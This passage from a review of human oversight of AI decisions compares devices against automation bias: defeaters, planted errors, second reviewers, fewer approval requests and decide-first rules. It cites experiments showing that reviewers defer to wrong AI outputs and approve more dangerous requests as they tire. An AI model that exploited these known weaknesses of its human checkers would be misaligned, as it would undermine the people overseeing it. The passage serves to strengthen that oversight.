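Defeaters present evidence against the system's output instead of asking questions. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from a 2025 framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the system's data or processing, such as a bank statement that the fraud model could not read. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a tenancy agreement that supports the claimant's story. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters to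 counter automation bias, because reviewers have to weigh specific evidence against the system's output.

They did not test defeaters either. The closest evidence comes from the chatbot study by Recchia and colleagues, in which people who first read arguments for both answers deferred less but were not significantly more accurate overall. Research on debate and critique between models is also relevant, though those methods were developed mainly for training AI.

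Jovchevski and colleagues worry that too many defeaters would overwhelm reviewers or lead them to ignore the warnings. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, and a defeater appears for 80% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The reviewer will see 160 justified warnings and 980 unjustified ones, so only 14% of the warnings point to a real error. A reviewer who notices this may start dismissing them all. Defeaters are therefore likely to work best where the system makes many mistakes or the warnings are very specific.

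### Planted errors, second reviewers and fewer requests

An organisation can measure a reviewer's vigilance by planting errors, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Adding 50 planted errors to 10,000 cases increases the workload by only 0.5%. If the reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation has to withdraw it before it does harm.

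Planting errors might also improve vigilance by making errors more frequent. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones. The participants searched the images themselves and had no AI verdict to defer to, so the benefit may not carry over to reviewing an AI's work.

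The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches. Skitka tested the effect of adding a second person in another experiment for NASA, with 144 students who did the simulated flight task alone or in pairs. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

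If one person misses about 31% of events, two equally good observers working independently should both miss only about 10%. But the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, and each student may have relied on the other or on the aid. A second reviewer is more likely to help if the two work separately. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, taking a majority vote of several people's separate verdicts raised accuracy.

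Skitka also tested simpler devices. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Training that explained automation bias and how to avoid it reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, which was still over 40% of the wrong instructions. Students with this training missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

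Sending reviewers fewer requests could reduce the fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed. The testers refused 17% of dangerous requests early in a session and 5% later. If a filter handled most requests and users kept refusing at the 17% rate, they would stop more dangerous actions than they would at 5% without the filter, as long as it passed on at least 30% of the dangerous requests. Even if it passed on all of them, users would still approve 83%, so they would need another safeguard. These estimates are uncertain because Anthropic did not test whether fewer requests restore attention.

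A related idea is to have the AI give advice only when it is likely to help. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group gets advice on all eight tasks and another on only six. All the advice is correct, so the experiment can show whether selective advice changes how readily people accept good advice, but not whether it helps them catch the AI's errors.

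### The devices compared

| Device | Cause of deference it addresses | Extra time for the reviewer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide-first rule | The system's answer shapes the reviewer's view from the start | A full judgment in every case | Several trials with conflicting results |
| Explanations | The reviewer cannot check the output cheaply | Reading time, which easier checking may repay | Many trials; they help when checking is easy and can otherwise mislead |
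| Display of uncertainty | The reviewer trusts every output equally | A few seconds | Few trials, mixed results |
| Reflection machine | The reviewer accepts the output without questioning it | Time to answer, in every case | One encouraging trial of similar questions; the full device rests on argument |
| Defeaters | Evidence against the output is hard to see | Depends on the number of warnings | Rests on argument and indirect evidence |
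| Planted errors | Errors are so rare that the reviewer stops looking | Small | Good as a measurement; only indirect evidence that they improve vigilance |
| Second reviewer | One person relies on the system and nobody else looks | About double | No benefit in a flight simulation; separate verdicts are more promising |
| Fewer requests | Repeated approvals wear down attention | Saves time | Indirect |

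### Why the results conflict

The meal and heart-sound trials agree that people with a faulty AI do worse than people without one, and that deciding first does not restore their accuracy. They disagree on whether it helps at all. A simple formula helps to explain how it could work in one setting and fail in another. Let d be the share of the system's errors that a reviewer would catch alone, and s the share of those correct verdicts that the reviewer gives up after seeing the system's answer. In a yes-or-no task, reviewers who are wrong at first will agree with the mistaken system, so they have no reason to look again. Therefore:

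errors caught = d × (1 − s)

If doctors would catch 80% of the AI's errors alone but catch only 52% after seeing its answers, they have given up 35% of their correct verdicts on those cases. Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer can raise the share of errors they would catch alone, because it makes them look at the case, but it does not stop them from giving up a correct verdict afterwards.

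Skilled reviewers are better at detecting errors and may also defer less to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

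How much a person likes demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, may also affect how well these devices work. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats the trait as particularly relevant to how people differ in their response to AI support. An office that tests a device only on reviewers who like demanding thought may therefore overestimate how well it will work for everyone else.

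The trials also differ in how easy the errors are to detect. Anyone who looks at the plate may see that the AI has overlooked the rice, but it takes training to hear a heart murmur, and no one can see a psychiatric patient's future violence. Where reviewers cannot detect an error even when they check carefully, d is close to zero, and no device that makes them check harder will help. They need new evidence, such as another test, or a colleague who knows more.

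A heavy workload can lower d and raise s. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people are particularly likely to rely too much on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice shifted the pathology experts' estimates more when they were under time pressure. Forcing devices add to the workload. If judging each case first takes five minutes, a benefits officer can handle 96 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 200. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, partly because doctors developed alert fatigue.

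A rule that people must decide before seeing the AI's answer depends on how carefully they make that first decision. Someone who can revise it later may enter a guess just to see the AI's answer. Incentives can help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a study in which people asked for AI advice much less often when they were offered money for right answers. In another of its studies, the same incentive made people with AI advice more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka in which accountability reduced errors only when people had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

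Experimenters also find it hard to tell whether someone reached a first verdict carefully. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, observe that there is no simple way to measure mental engagement and propose developing a questionnaire. But people may misjudge their own engagement, as the estate agents misjudged how much the altered prices had influenced them. An office could learn more by combining a decide-first rule with planted errors. Reviewers who miss the errors in their first verdicts lack either care or the skill to see them, while those who catch the errors and then change their minds are deferring to the system.
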